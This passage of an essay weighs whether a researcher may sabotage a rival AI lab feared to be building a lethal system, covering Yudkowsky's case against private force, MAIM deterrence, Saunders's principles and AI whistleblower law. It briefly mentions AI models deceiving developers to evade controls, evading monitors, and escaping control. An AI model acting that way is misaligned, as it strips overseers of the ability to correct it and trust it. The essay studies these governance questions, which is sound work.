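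Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Deontological Bars?*, adds a reason for firm rules that applies even to people with excellent judgement. Suppose a forecaster can see that killing a bad leader would bring a better one to power. Far more people believe they can foresee this than actually can. If all of them acted, every leader would face constant attempts on their life, and the country would collapse or become a police state, so the only stable rule is one that the real forecasters also follow.

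Exceptions also destroy the benefit other people get from relying on a rule. Yudkowsky's example is the Catholic confessional. A murderer who plans to kill again may confess to a priest, who may talk him out of it, but he confesses only because priests never report what they hear. If priests made an exception for murderers, murderers would stop confessing. Ordinary promises work in much the same way. In *Seq Rerun Prices or Bindings?*, a later discussion of that example, one participant refused to add "unless my future self decides the promise is stupid" to every promise, because this would make promises far too weak.

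### When everyone's life is at stake

Critics call this view rule worship, meaning obeying a rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good. The charge seems especially serious if a lab is about to kill everyone. In *Sarah Connor and Existential Risk*, a 2011 forum discussion about researchers who might build an unsafe AI, one participant protested that the end of the species was no time to worry about "upholding your culture's moral ideals".

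Another participant answered that countless people have believed they must kill someone peaceful to save the world, and that there is no evidence any of them was right. This lack of evidence is less conclusive than it sounds, because a prevented catastrophe would leave little trace. But mistaken killings have happened, and higher stakes do not make anyone's judgement more accurate. A commenter on *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* argued that when an enormous number of lives is at stake, it is more important not to rely on a plan that merely seems likely to work.

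In the base-rate example, the rule prevents 495 mistaken acts and 90 necessary ones, so breaking it does more good than harm on average if a necessary act does more than 5.5 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. If the necessary acts would save humanity and the mistaken ones would only wreck some computers, the rule does far more harm than good. The rule may be worth keeping if mistaken attacks can themselves make a catastrophe more likely. The argument from corrupted reasoning therefore shows that the developer's conviction is poor evidence, but it does not by itself show that nobody should ever act.

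Yudkowsky was unsure whether any ethical injunction should bind in every possible situation. He discussed Knut Haukelid, who in 1944 helped sink a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's atomic research, killing eighteen people. Haukelid had considered warning a watchman who had helped the saboteurs, but kept silent to protect the mission. Yudkowsky thought Germany very probably would not have built a bomb even without the sabotage, yet wrote that he "can't say a word against it".

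This concession does little to help the developer, because Haukelid was fighting an occupying army in a declared war and his superiors in London had approved the sinking. Even so, the attack may have been unnecessary. Yudkowsky has not relaxed the rule for AI. According to a comment on his essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, when people asked him in 2026 whether terrorism would be worth it if it could stop AI, he denied having said it would be and linked to the 2008 argument.

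### When doing nothing is the selfish choice

A decision not to intervene can be self-serving too. The developer at lab A has a salary, colleagues, a respected position and perhaps shares in the company, and may lose all of them by objecting. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) acknowledged that holding Anthropic shares brought "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". Carlsmith planned to manage personal finances so that leaving would be easy. A reader asked why someone whose job might include judging whether a model was safe should accept shares at all.

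This objection is a good one because the argument for injunctions depends on the direction of the bias. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who overestimate the harm that their self-interested acts do to others. They would need the opposite rule, "the ends do not prohibit the means", or they would suffocate for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. If frontier researchers are mostly biased towards comfort, a rule that only forbids action could make matters worse.

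But a bias towards comfort is a reason to distrust the decision to keep quiet and carry on working, and it doesn't make sabotage any more likely to succeed. The developer can distrust both attractive conclusions, that they should sabotage lab B and that they should work loyally at lab A for another year. Resigning or speaking publicly requires some sacrifice and gives the developer no control over anyone else, so neither a desire for comfort nor a desire for control gives them much reason to do it. Still, a public resignation can bring fame, and a dramatic warning can be motivated by vanity.

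### When one's own employer is the danger

Rules against harming others are less useful to someone whose employer may be the main danger. They forbid a developer at an AI lab to damage its computers, but it is unclear whether they also forbid improving its models. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think there is a firm rule against supporting such companies. Alexander illustrates their reasoning with two competing companies, one whose product has an 80% chance of leading to disaster and one whose product has a 90% chance. Helping the first might reduce the danger, but in their view this doesn't justify it, just as being 10% less brutal than the other guards wouldn't justify working at a concentration camp.

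Alexander proposes a test for when such a rule binds. You should not do something that would be bad if everyone did it, unless others already break the rule in a way that makes you certain to lose by keeping it. The world would be better without armies, but Ukraine may keep one because its enemies would not disarm. The test forbids the developer from sabotaging lab B, since AI companies do not generally destroy each other's equipment. It is much less clear about working for lab A. Tens of thousands of people already work for AI companies, so Alexander doubts that any functioning rule against it remains. He admits that the same reasoning would allow someone to take the guard's job, which suggests that the test is too lenient.

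*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* (2026), a reply to Alexander, proposes that whether an employee may work at a lab depends on what the employee believes about it. Someone who thinks the lab is likely to cause a catastrophe must not work there, while a colleague who honestly thinks it is safe does nothing forbidden. This seems a fair way to assign blame, but it is a weak guide to conduct because an employee can keep a well-paid job by never quite reaching the belief that would oblige them to leave. One commenter also objected that a rule should coordinate people with different beliefs and values, which it can't do if each person's beliefs determine whether it applies.

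Such rules therefore exclude some of the developer's options without determining which of the others to choose. Resigning breaks neither a rule against sabotage nor a rule against helping to build a lethal system, so an employee who is sure that lab A is dangerous always has at least one permissible option. An employee who is unsure could follow Yudkowsky's advice about temptation and decide, before the next promotion or grant of shares, what evidence would convince them to leave.

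## The view that only law and states may use force

Even if every researcher keeps a firm rule against sabotage, somebody may still have to stop a lethal project by force. Yudkowsky thinks only governments should do it. He wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after the attack on Sam Altman's home. The essay assumes that superintelligence would kill everyone, and argues that private violence would still be wrong and useless.

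### Force that people can predict and avoid

Yudkowsky begins with the libertarian complaint that all government rests on violence. Someone who refuses to pay a tax, then refuses to pay the fine, and then tries to escape from jail will eventually face a gun. He accepts this, but thinks people can predict and avoid a well-run state's violence, unlike a bandit's. They know that nobody will shoot them if they pay the tax. The force also comes from a short list of authorities, whose rules an ordinary person can learn. Those rules may still be unjust, but even a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest knows how to stay safe.

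Private sabotage adds to the authorities a lab must satisfy, and the lab cannot know who they all are. Lab B's staff can find out what the law requires of them, but not what every frightened researcher in the industry will tolerate. One researcher might attack when a training run passes a certain size and another when a model deceives its testers, so satisfying the first would not protect lab B from the second.

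Yudkowsky wants a law that would gather the specialised chips used to train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres, and allow their use only under international supervision. He admits that this means using force. But Altman, for example, could avoid that force by following the same rule as everyone else and not building a superintelligence.

### Why private violence would fail

Yudkowsky thinks who should regulate a product depends on whom it can hurt. If it endangers only willing customers, the matter is mostly between them and the company. Cigarette smoke harms people nearby, so cities and countries can make their own rules. A superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people everywhere, so a ban has to cover Iceland too. When supporters of a proposed national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them a superintelligence could kill people just as easily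 from another country. They later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

The same reasoning counts against sabotage. Expected value can justify sabotage only if it makes a catastrophe less likely, and Yudkowsky argues, in effect, that it would barely reduce the risk because other companies would buy the chips and carry on. Greater certainty about the danger does not change this. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not work whether the parent was 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis.

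One reader objected that this comparison misses how an attacker thinks, because Altman has some influence on AI, while puppies have nothing to do with cancer. The reader suggested comparing the attacker to someone who tries to end cancer by bombing nuclear power plants. The plants have some connection to cancer, but the bomber greatly overestimates how much destroying them would help.

Another reader argued that closing a leading lab could gain months for governments to pass laws and researchers to work on alignment. Yudkowsky's account allows for some delay. He says that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, but would make everyone die "after slightly more time". But he expects violence to set back the campaign for a ban, and cites research finding that nonviolent movements succeed more often.

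His argument about usefulness would fail if one lab were irreplaceable. The argument about predictable force would still apply, but it would then have to outweigh the chance of saving everyone.

### The sentence about an airstrike

In a 2023 article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Some opponents then claimed that he had called for bombing data centres, or even for using nuclear weapons on them.

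Yudkowsky says he was describing how states should enforce a ban that already existed and had been working, using conventional weapons and only after diplomacy had failed. He did not mean a private person attacking one data centre with a truck bomb while all the others kept running. He mentioned the airstrike because he wanted a treaty that countries would enforce, and because he expected critics to say he had not thought about enforcement.

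His example is North Korea, which he believes has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks diplomats should tell it plainly that the data centre will be destroyed unless it shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would answer an airstrike with nuclear weapons, but he would support the strike despite that risk. The 2023 article also said that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. His explanation answers the charge that he encouraged private violence, but people can still reasonably worry that his policy would start a war.

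Yudkowsky thinks that blunt warnings make war less likely. He cites a view that Germany invaded Poland in 1939 partly because Hitler mistook Britain's polite diplomatic language for weakness. A reader of the essay disputed this, saying that Hitler's foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, had convinced himself and Hitler that the British were bluffing. If the reader is right, Hitler's main mistake was not believing the warning, and a government could make the same mistake about a clearly worded AI treaty.

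Nuclear weapons are also Yudkowsky's main evidence that a ban is possible. People who feared them in 1945 built a coalition instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines, and the United States and the Soviet Union later cooperated against the spread of the bomb despite their hostility. This greatly slowed proliferation without a world dictatorship, which some people at the time had thought necessary.

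But the effort did not stop every country that wanted a bomb, as his own example of North Korea shows. By his reasoning, a single failure to stop superintelligence could be fatal. A ban that worked as well as the nuclear one might therefore only delay superintelligence, though the delay would still be valuable if researchers used the time to learn how to align it.

### When the law refuses to act

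One commenter asked what people should do if AI companies use their wealth to block every useful law. Another replied that anyone who cannot win in the legislature is even less likely to defeat the American and Chinese armed forces. This is a good argument against an armed campaign but a weaker one against a single act of secret sabotage. Yudkowsky's argument applies to both, because other labs would take over lab B's work whether or not the legislature had failed. Sabotage would therefore be no more useful after a government refused to act, even though the danger would be greater.

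A different objection came from a commenter who agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only states can provide it. The commenter gave the example of the English Parliament, which fought King Charles I in the 1640s. In the commenter's view, Parliament used force legitimately because it upheld norms that the king was violating, not because of its official position. States can also punish unpredictably, so that obeying the law does not protect people from punishment. A reader in Russia wrote that laws there make everybody guilty of something, so officials can punish anyone they choose.

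This objection seems right. If predictability is what makes force acceptable, a capricious state fails the test, and a body outside the state could in principle pass it. But the developer at lab A is in a very different position from Parliament, which had known members and established procedures and accused the king of breaking existing rules. The developer would act alone and in secret, against a lab that has broken no law. A large association of researchers would be more like Parliament if it published standards for every lab and heard lab B's side before judging it. It could also put pressure on lab B without force, for example by asking its members not to work there.

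### States that act alone

A state that attacks a foreign project without an international mandate also fails Yudkowsky's standard. If China secretly damaged an American training run, it would not be enforcing any published rule, and the American engineers could not have known how to avoid the attack.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, consider a future in which countries hold back each other's AI by threatening such attacks. They compare this scenario, "Threat of Sabotage", with three others. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements. "Lock-in" means a lasting and harmful political order, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

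| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop AI development, then stop it together | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
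| Threat of Sabotage | Countries threaten to disrupt each other's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Threats of sabotage would slow AI down and need little cooperation. There are precedents, including Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear research and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. But the arrangement is stable only if countries can discover and stop a forbidden project quickly enough. Let *D* be the time they need to detect it, *R* the time they need to respond, and *B* the "breakout time", in which a rival could secretly advance beyond the permitted level. Then

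*D* + *R* < *B*.

Rivals have a good chance of noticing a dangerous system in time if it requires a huge training run, but they may miss one that needs only a little extra training of an existing model. Countries could reduce *D* by letting each other inspect, as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed reconnaissance flights over its members' territory. They could increase *B* by dismantling data centres, as navies destroyed ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Barnett and Scher note that with enough of these changes the arrangement would resemble the shared off switch they prefer.

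Another difficulty is that the labs' security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a dangerous model, yet weak enough for rival governments to see what a lab was doing and interfere. Even if all this worked, countries that no longer feared each other might still rush to build superintelligence for profit.

### The dispute over deterrence

The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It appears in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, while a state that lost control of one could destroy them. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project before it was finished. The paper proposes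 making these threats more orderly through warnings, inspections and increasingly severe responses. Its clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this red line comes too late and is too hard to detect. Labs automate their research gradually, so a country could advance in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know even less. Inspections would help, but the proposal relies on threats of sabotage to obtain them, and a government cannot make a convincing threat against activity it cannot yet detect.

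MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined country. In the war games its analyst had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress. A delay might not deter a government that expected superintelligence to bring permanent dominance. Rivals might then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would make a wider war more likely. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because outsiders can monitor these more easily.

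Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact red line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. If talks failed to make the limits clear, early and mild acts of sabotage would do so.

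Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame deterrence for risks of escalation that come from the race itself. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor and its rivals are defending themselves. The developer at lab A could say the same about lab B, and would likewise have to judge whether the evidence of a threat was good enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that a race also makes escalation more likely, but still counts escalation as a serious drawback of deterrence. It expects deterrence to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving.

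Yudkowsky wants threats to be as clear as possible, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja think some ambiguity can be useful. Ambiguity may make a cautious government stay well away from the line that would trigger sabotage. But engineers who do not know where that line is cannot be sure of avoiding it, and if they learn where it is only from the first act of sabotage, they have had no fair warning. MAIM would meet Yudkowsky's standard only in its most developed form, with agreed limits and inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to this form, because it gives states a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

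The policy analyst Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates how likely deterrence is to work. He puts the chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at 70%. If it does, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through attacks. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is

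0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

These are one person's guesses. Raising each by ten percentage points would give deterrence a 39% chance of success, so it would still probably fail.

### Where international agreement stands

Governments have begun to talk about controlling AI, but they have not agreed to stop or limit its development. In September 2026 the United States said it would ask the G20, a group of major economies, not to create new bodies to govern AI. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which the G20 issued the next day, opens with the benefits of AI for industry and economic growth. Stan (2026) points out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the G20 cannot compel anyone, although governments cite its agreed wording when they act at home.

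Later that month the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not restrict what either country may build.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it.

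Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). Britain will seek international agreement before passing its own AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), even though Parliament has pressed for stronger oversight at home.

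The Manchester Compact is much weaker than the treaty Yudkowsky wants. Burnham's announcement proposes no limit on chips or training runs and no penalty for a country that ignores the agreement. But independent checks could help settle the dispute between labs A and B, since outside experts could examine lab B's safeguards and tell both sides what they found.

### What the developer should do without such a law

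On Yudkowsky's view, the task left to the developer at lab A is to help bring about the law. Resigning would not achieve this by itself. Researchers often say that someone else would take their place if they resigned, and Yudkowsky thinks this is true, whether or not it excuses them for staying.

The developer does have knowledge that governments need. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, including which AI abilities should count as a red line, how much computing power these abilities require, and how governments could check that nobody is breaking an agreement. People who train frontier systems are well placed to answer some of these questions.

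This work could matter even if no government is ready to act. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that states usually restrict a dangerous technology only after it has frightened them. The Cuban Missile Crisis came before the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and a chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 helped bring about the Chemical Weapons Convention. The commenter therefore advised people worried about AI to prepare laws and countermeasures before a crisis. The weakness of this plan is that the first clear demonstration of superintelligence might also be the catastrophe.

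The rule against private force also applies if the developer gives lab B's secrets to a foreign government so that it can sabotage the lab. Even if a state carried out the attack, the developer would have made a private decision to have lab B attacked without legal authority. Reporting the danger to a regulator in lab B's own country is different, because the regulator must follow rules that lab B can read and challenge.

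Yudkowsky offers the developer nothing more forceful, even if lab B is about to finish its system and no law is coming. He says that desperation does not make a useless act useful. But a developer who believed that lab B was years ahead of everyone else might not accept that stopping it would be useless. The remaining reason for restraint would be that people should not have to live with force they cannot predict or avoid, and someone who expected everyone to die might not find that strong enough.

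## The view that researchers should persuade, refuse and disclose

A developer at lab A who fears lab B's project can argue with lab B's engineers, refuse certain work, resign, sign an open letter or take evidence to an official, all without waiting for a treaty. People who favour these means may think the danger is large, but they also think that someone who may be wrong, and who cannot stop every lab alone, does more good by involving other people than by acting in their place.

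### Why bring other people in

Reporting a danger adds a second judgement before anyone uses force. In the earlier base-rate example, researchers were convinced on 585 occasions and wrong on 495 of them. Suppose they were convinced each time that a project was lethal, and reported it to an agency instead of attacking. If the agency were as accurate as the researchers and its errors were unrelated to theirs, it would confirm 81 of the 90 lethal projects and about 25 of the 495 harmless ones. Reporting would therefore prevent about 470 mistaken attacks but miss nine more lethal projects, provided the agency had the power to act and used it in time.

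Lawful methods also let lab B reply and leave the two labs able to negotiate afterwards. Any agreement on testing or the pace of development will need both of them.

Persuasion can still go badly wrong. Saunders cites Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein, who wrote to warn President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible. By the end of the war neither had any say over how the government used the bomb, and Einstein said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. A researcher who alarms a government about lab B might likewise prompt it to start its own project.

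### Saunders's principles

Saunders published *Principles for the AGI Race* in 2024, after resigning from OpenAI, where he had worked for three years. He wanted rules that would limit the damage if the person following them turned out to be wrong. His first rule is to seek broad and legitimate authority. He thinks a high-risk decision should at least involve people who have no money or power at stake. He also doubts that people who have spent years making a system safe can think critically about the dangers that remain.

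Secrecy is a common excuse for not consulting anyone. Saunders accepts this excuse only where there is a specific threat, and suggests asking people about hypothetical cases in advance. The developer could ask what should happen if some lab trained a system with certain warning signs, without revealing anything about lab B.

His second principle is that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. A benefit 1.1 times the harm would not be enough, though one ten times the harm might be, after independent review. Saunders also ranks the evidence a lab might offer that its system is safe. Mathematical proof would be best, though he thinks it is impossible for AI. Solid theory comes next, followed by a safety case that scientists broadly accept, and then extensive testing that fails to find dangerous abilities. An argument that no independent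 person has examined is second to last, and "vibes" are last. A secret plan for sabotage would rest on that kind of unexamined argument.

Four more principles concern racing, which Saunders defines as justifying a harmful step on the ground that it is better for the world if you win than if someone else does. A lab in a race should write down the conditions under which it would stop, keep accurate information about its competitors, consider how bad a competitor's victory would be, and seriously try alternatives to racing. He counts sabotage among the alternatives, but he would not condone it today, and would never condone it by anyone except a government. The last two principles are to avoid giving power to people whom nobody can hold to account, and to notice when you can no longer keep your own principles, in which case he thinks the safest default is to leave.

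Saunders says he fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting, which he considers appropriate when a failure would be unrecoverable. This is a good reason for lab B not to launch. It is less decisive for the developer, because if lab B's system is lethal, doing nothing is the unrecoverable failure. Requiring independent review is more useful here, because it applies to both labs, whichever of them is right.

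### Many institutions instead of one

Critch applies a similar idea to the whole world. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* distinguishes a pivotal outcome, a change that puts humanity on a safer course, from the way people bring it about. A single institution imposes a pivotal act, whereas several states and companies each carry out part of a pivotal process. In Critch's example, the internet becomes far more secure and gains an "AI immune system", a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable machines that appear to be running a rogue AI. One group might design the devices and others install them in their own countries.

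Critch thinks a process would be safer than a pivotal act because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier because it would avoid the fear and mistrust that a lab's plan for such an act creates. Critch does not predict that humanity will manage the coordination this needs.

Yudkowsky objected that this would still mean coercing unwilling countries, and asked how anyone could be sure that the resulting "world dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. Another reader thought that pulse devices of this sort would need an explosive warhead, so a false alarm about a computer in Russia or China could mean firing a missile into that country. A third argued that software complex enough to recognise a rogue AI would be complex enough for the AI to hack.

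These are good objections to the immune system, but Critch was discussing who should build it and had set aside whether it would work, so they don't undermine the distinction. One advantage of a process is that people can learn from its early stages. For example, if one country's monitoring keeps raising false alarms, its neighbours can decline to copy it.

### Argument, refusal and resignation

Labs can sometimes test each other's claims. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each examined the other's released models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. An exchange like this could correct a mistake by either of our two labs. But a lab is less likely to give a competitor access to a system it is still training, and that is the system the developer fears.

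Researchers can change a lab's rules by arguing from inside it. Saunders describes how OpenAI drafted its Preparedness Framework, which sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are. The first draft defined a "Critical" level of risk, at which a system might threaten humanity, but did not say whether OpenAI would release such a system. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release systems at the two highest levels unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted it. They had less success over who would decide. The chief executive could still overrule the company's safety advisers, and Saunders saw no clear role for outsiders.

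Joint refusal puts more pressure on managers, who can replace one engineer more easily than a whole team. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, but the Pentagon carried on with other contractors. Collective pressure does not always favour caution. In 2023 most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, and he returned within days. In our case, only lab B's staff can refuse to do its work. The developer does not work there, but can try to persuade them.

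Anyone can resign, and doing so makes a warning more credible because the person has given something up, but it also removes a critic from the project. The Manhattan Project continued after Joseph Rotblat left. By Saunders's account, many or all of the people who had argued alongside him for the limit on releases later left OpenAI. Each may have been right to go, but the next proposal to relax the rules would meet less resistance from inside.

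Someone who stays and objects may lose the job anyway. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. Outsiders can rarely tell whether such a denial is true, and colleagues may decide to keep quiet even if it is.

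### Petitions and open letters

In 1945 Szilárd and other scientists petitioned President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender, and give it a chance to accept them, before using the atomic bomb. As Saunders recounts, the petition never reached Truman. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law. A private appeal can fail because an official does not pass it on.

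An open letter avoids that problem. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

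Saunders had also received such an agreement. He had meant to leave quietly, but says the agreements broke his trust completely. Among other things, he worried that the company could dismiss a dissenting safety adviser and then use the adviser's shares to keep them from speaking to the public and the government.

This episode shows that publicity can change a company's conduct quickly and without any new law. But the demand was easy to meet, because OpenAI could give up its hold over departing employees without delaying any models. Lab B would have to give up far more if a letter asked it to abandon its main project. Open letters are probably better at making it safer for people with evidence to speak than at stopping a training run.

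### What the law protects

Protected disclosure means reporting a danger or wrongdoing with legal protection from retaliation. The table compares three sets of rules. The federal bill was still before Congress in August 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection, and their relatives | Employees; a version in the defence bill adds contractors |
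| What the person must reasonably believe | That the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act's safety rules | That someone has breached the AI Act or is likely to | That there is a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of the law |
| Who may receive the report | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Congress, the Justice Department or the person's own superiors |

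SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The risk must also arise from a model doing one of three things: helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Lab B's system, as the developer imagines it, fits the third.

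An employee who sues over retaliation need only show, on the balance of probabilities, that their report contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This helps the employee when the company gives another reason for a dismissal. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports to their directors every quarter.

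SB 53's protection for whistleblowers is narrower than it may look. Every employee may report a breach of the law, but only those responsible for safety incidents have explicit protection for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, finds it unclear which employees count as responsible. Contractors have no protection, even though labs often hire them to test models. A California Assembly analysis shows that amendments removed contractors from the bill and cut the maximum penalty for breaking its safety rules from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticised such late changes. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which could hardly deter a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the act's threshold for a "large"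 developer.

A report may also have no effect. As LawAI notes, California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from developers, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people, and the AI Act applies it to reports of breaches of the act. The directive doesn't protect reports of danger alone, but the act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach.

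The American bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would be the first federal law to protect AI workers specifically. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* records that 22 groups wrote in its favour, but Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still showed it in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. An employee who suffered retaliation could win back their job and twice the pay they lost.

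The bill has no threshold of 50 casualties. Sayidali and colleagues use the break-in at Hugging Face to show why this matters. Suppose an OpenAI employee had seen the risk beforehand and warned a government body. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected them, because most rules for private companies cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. The bill would let the employee report the danger without first working out which law the company might be breaking.

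### When the danger is at another lab

These rules mainly help people report their own employer. SB 53 forbids a lab from punishing an employee for revealing the dangers of its activities, so it does little for lab A's staff when the danger is at lab B. In any case, lab B cannot fire someone who works for lab A. The developer's bigger problem is a lack of evidence, since rumours from former colleagues are a weak basis for a reasonable belief. Repeating lab B's secrets could also expose both the developer and those colleagues to a lawsuit.

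Any member of the public may report a critical safety incident in California, but AGORA's text requires the Office of Emergency Services to review only developers' reports and lets it choose whether to review others. Most types of incident count only if they have already caused harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Someone at another company would seldom know that this had happened.

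The EU directive goes a little further, covering information about an organisation that the person has dealt with through work as well as about the employer. It might therefore protect a developer who had tested lab B's models under an agreement between the labs, but it would not protect one who had only heard gossip at a party.

The developer's best route is probably through someone at lab B who has seen the evidence and has a legal right to report it. Another route is to suggest a technical question to an official instead of making an accusation. If lab A's models started evading their monitors once they reached a certain level of ability, the developer could, with lab A's permission, describe the test that revealed this and suggest that the official ask every lab for its results. Lab B could then show that it had found and fixed the problem. A refusal to answer would also be informative,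 though the official might have no power to act on it.

### Agreements between labs

Labs could also agree to slow down or help each other. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A promise like this could make racing less attractive, because the lab in second place would join the winner instead of losing everything. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project was safe enough, and labs A and B disagree about that. In 2024 Saunders thought the clause was mostly unrealistic.

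In September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on frontier AI safety. The accord, which Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* describes as voluntary, calls for technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards.

The accord had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out those the White House announced in December. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee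 that will review compliance.

For the developer at lab A, an auditor inside lab B could be very useful, because the auditor could see evidence that a competitor cannot. The auditor's usefulness depends on whether it examines systems in training, publishes anything, and can get the company to act on its findings. The companies hire their own auditors, and a firm that wants to keep its client has a reason to limit its criticism. The accord also doesn't bind any Chinese lab.

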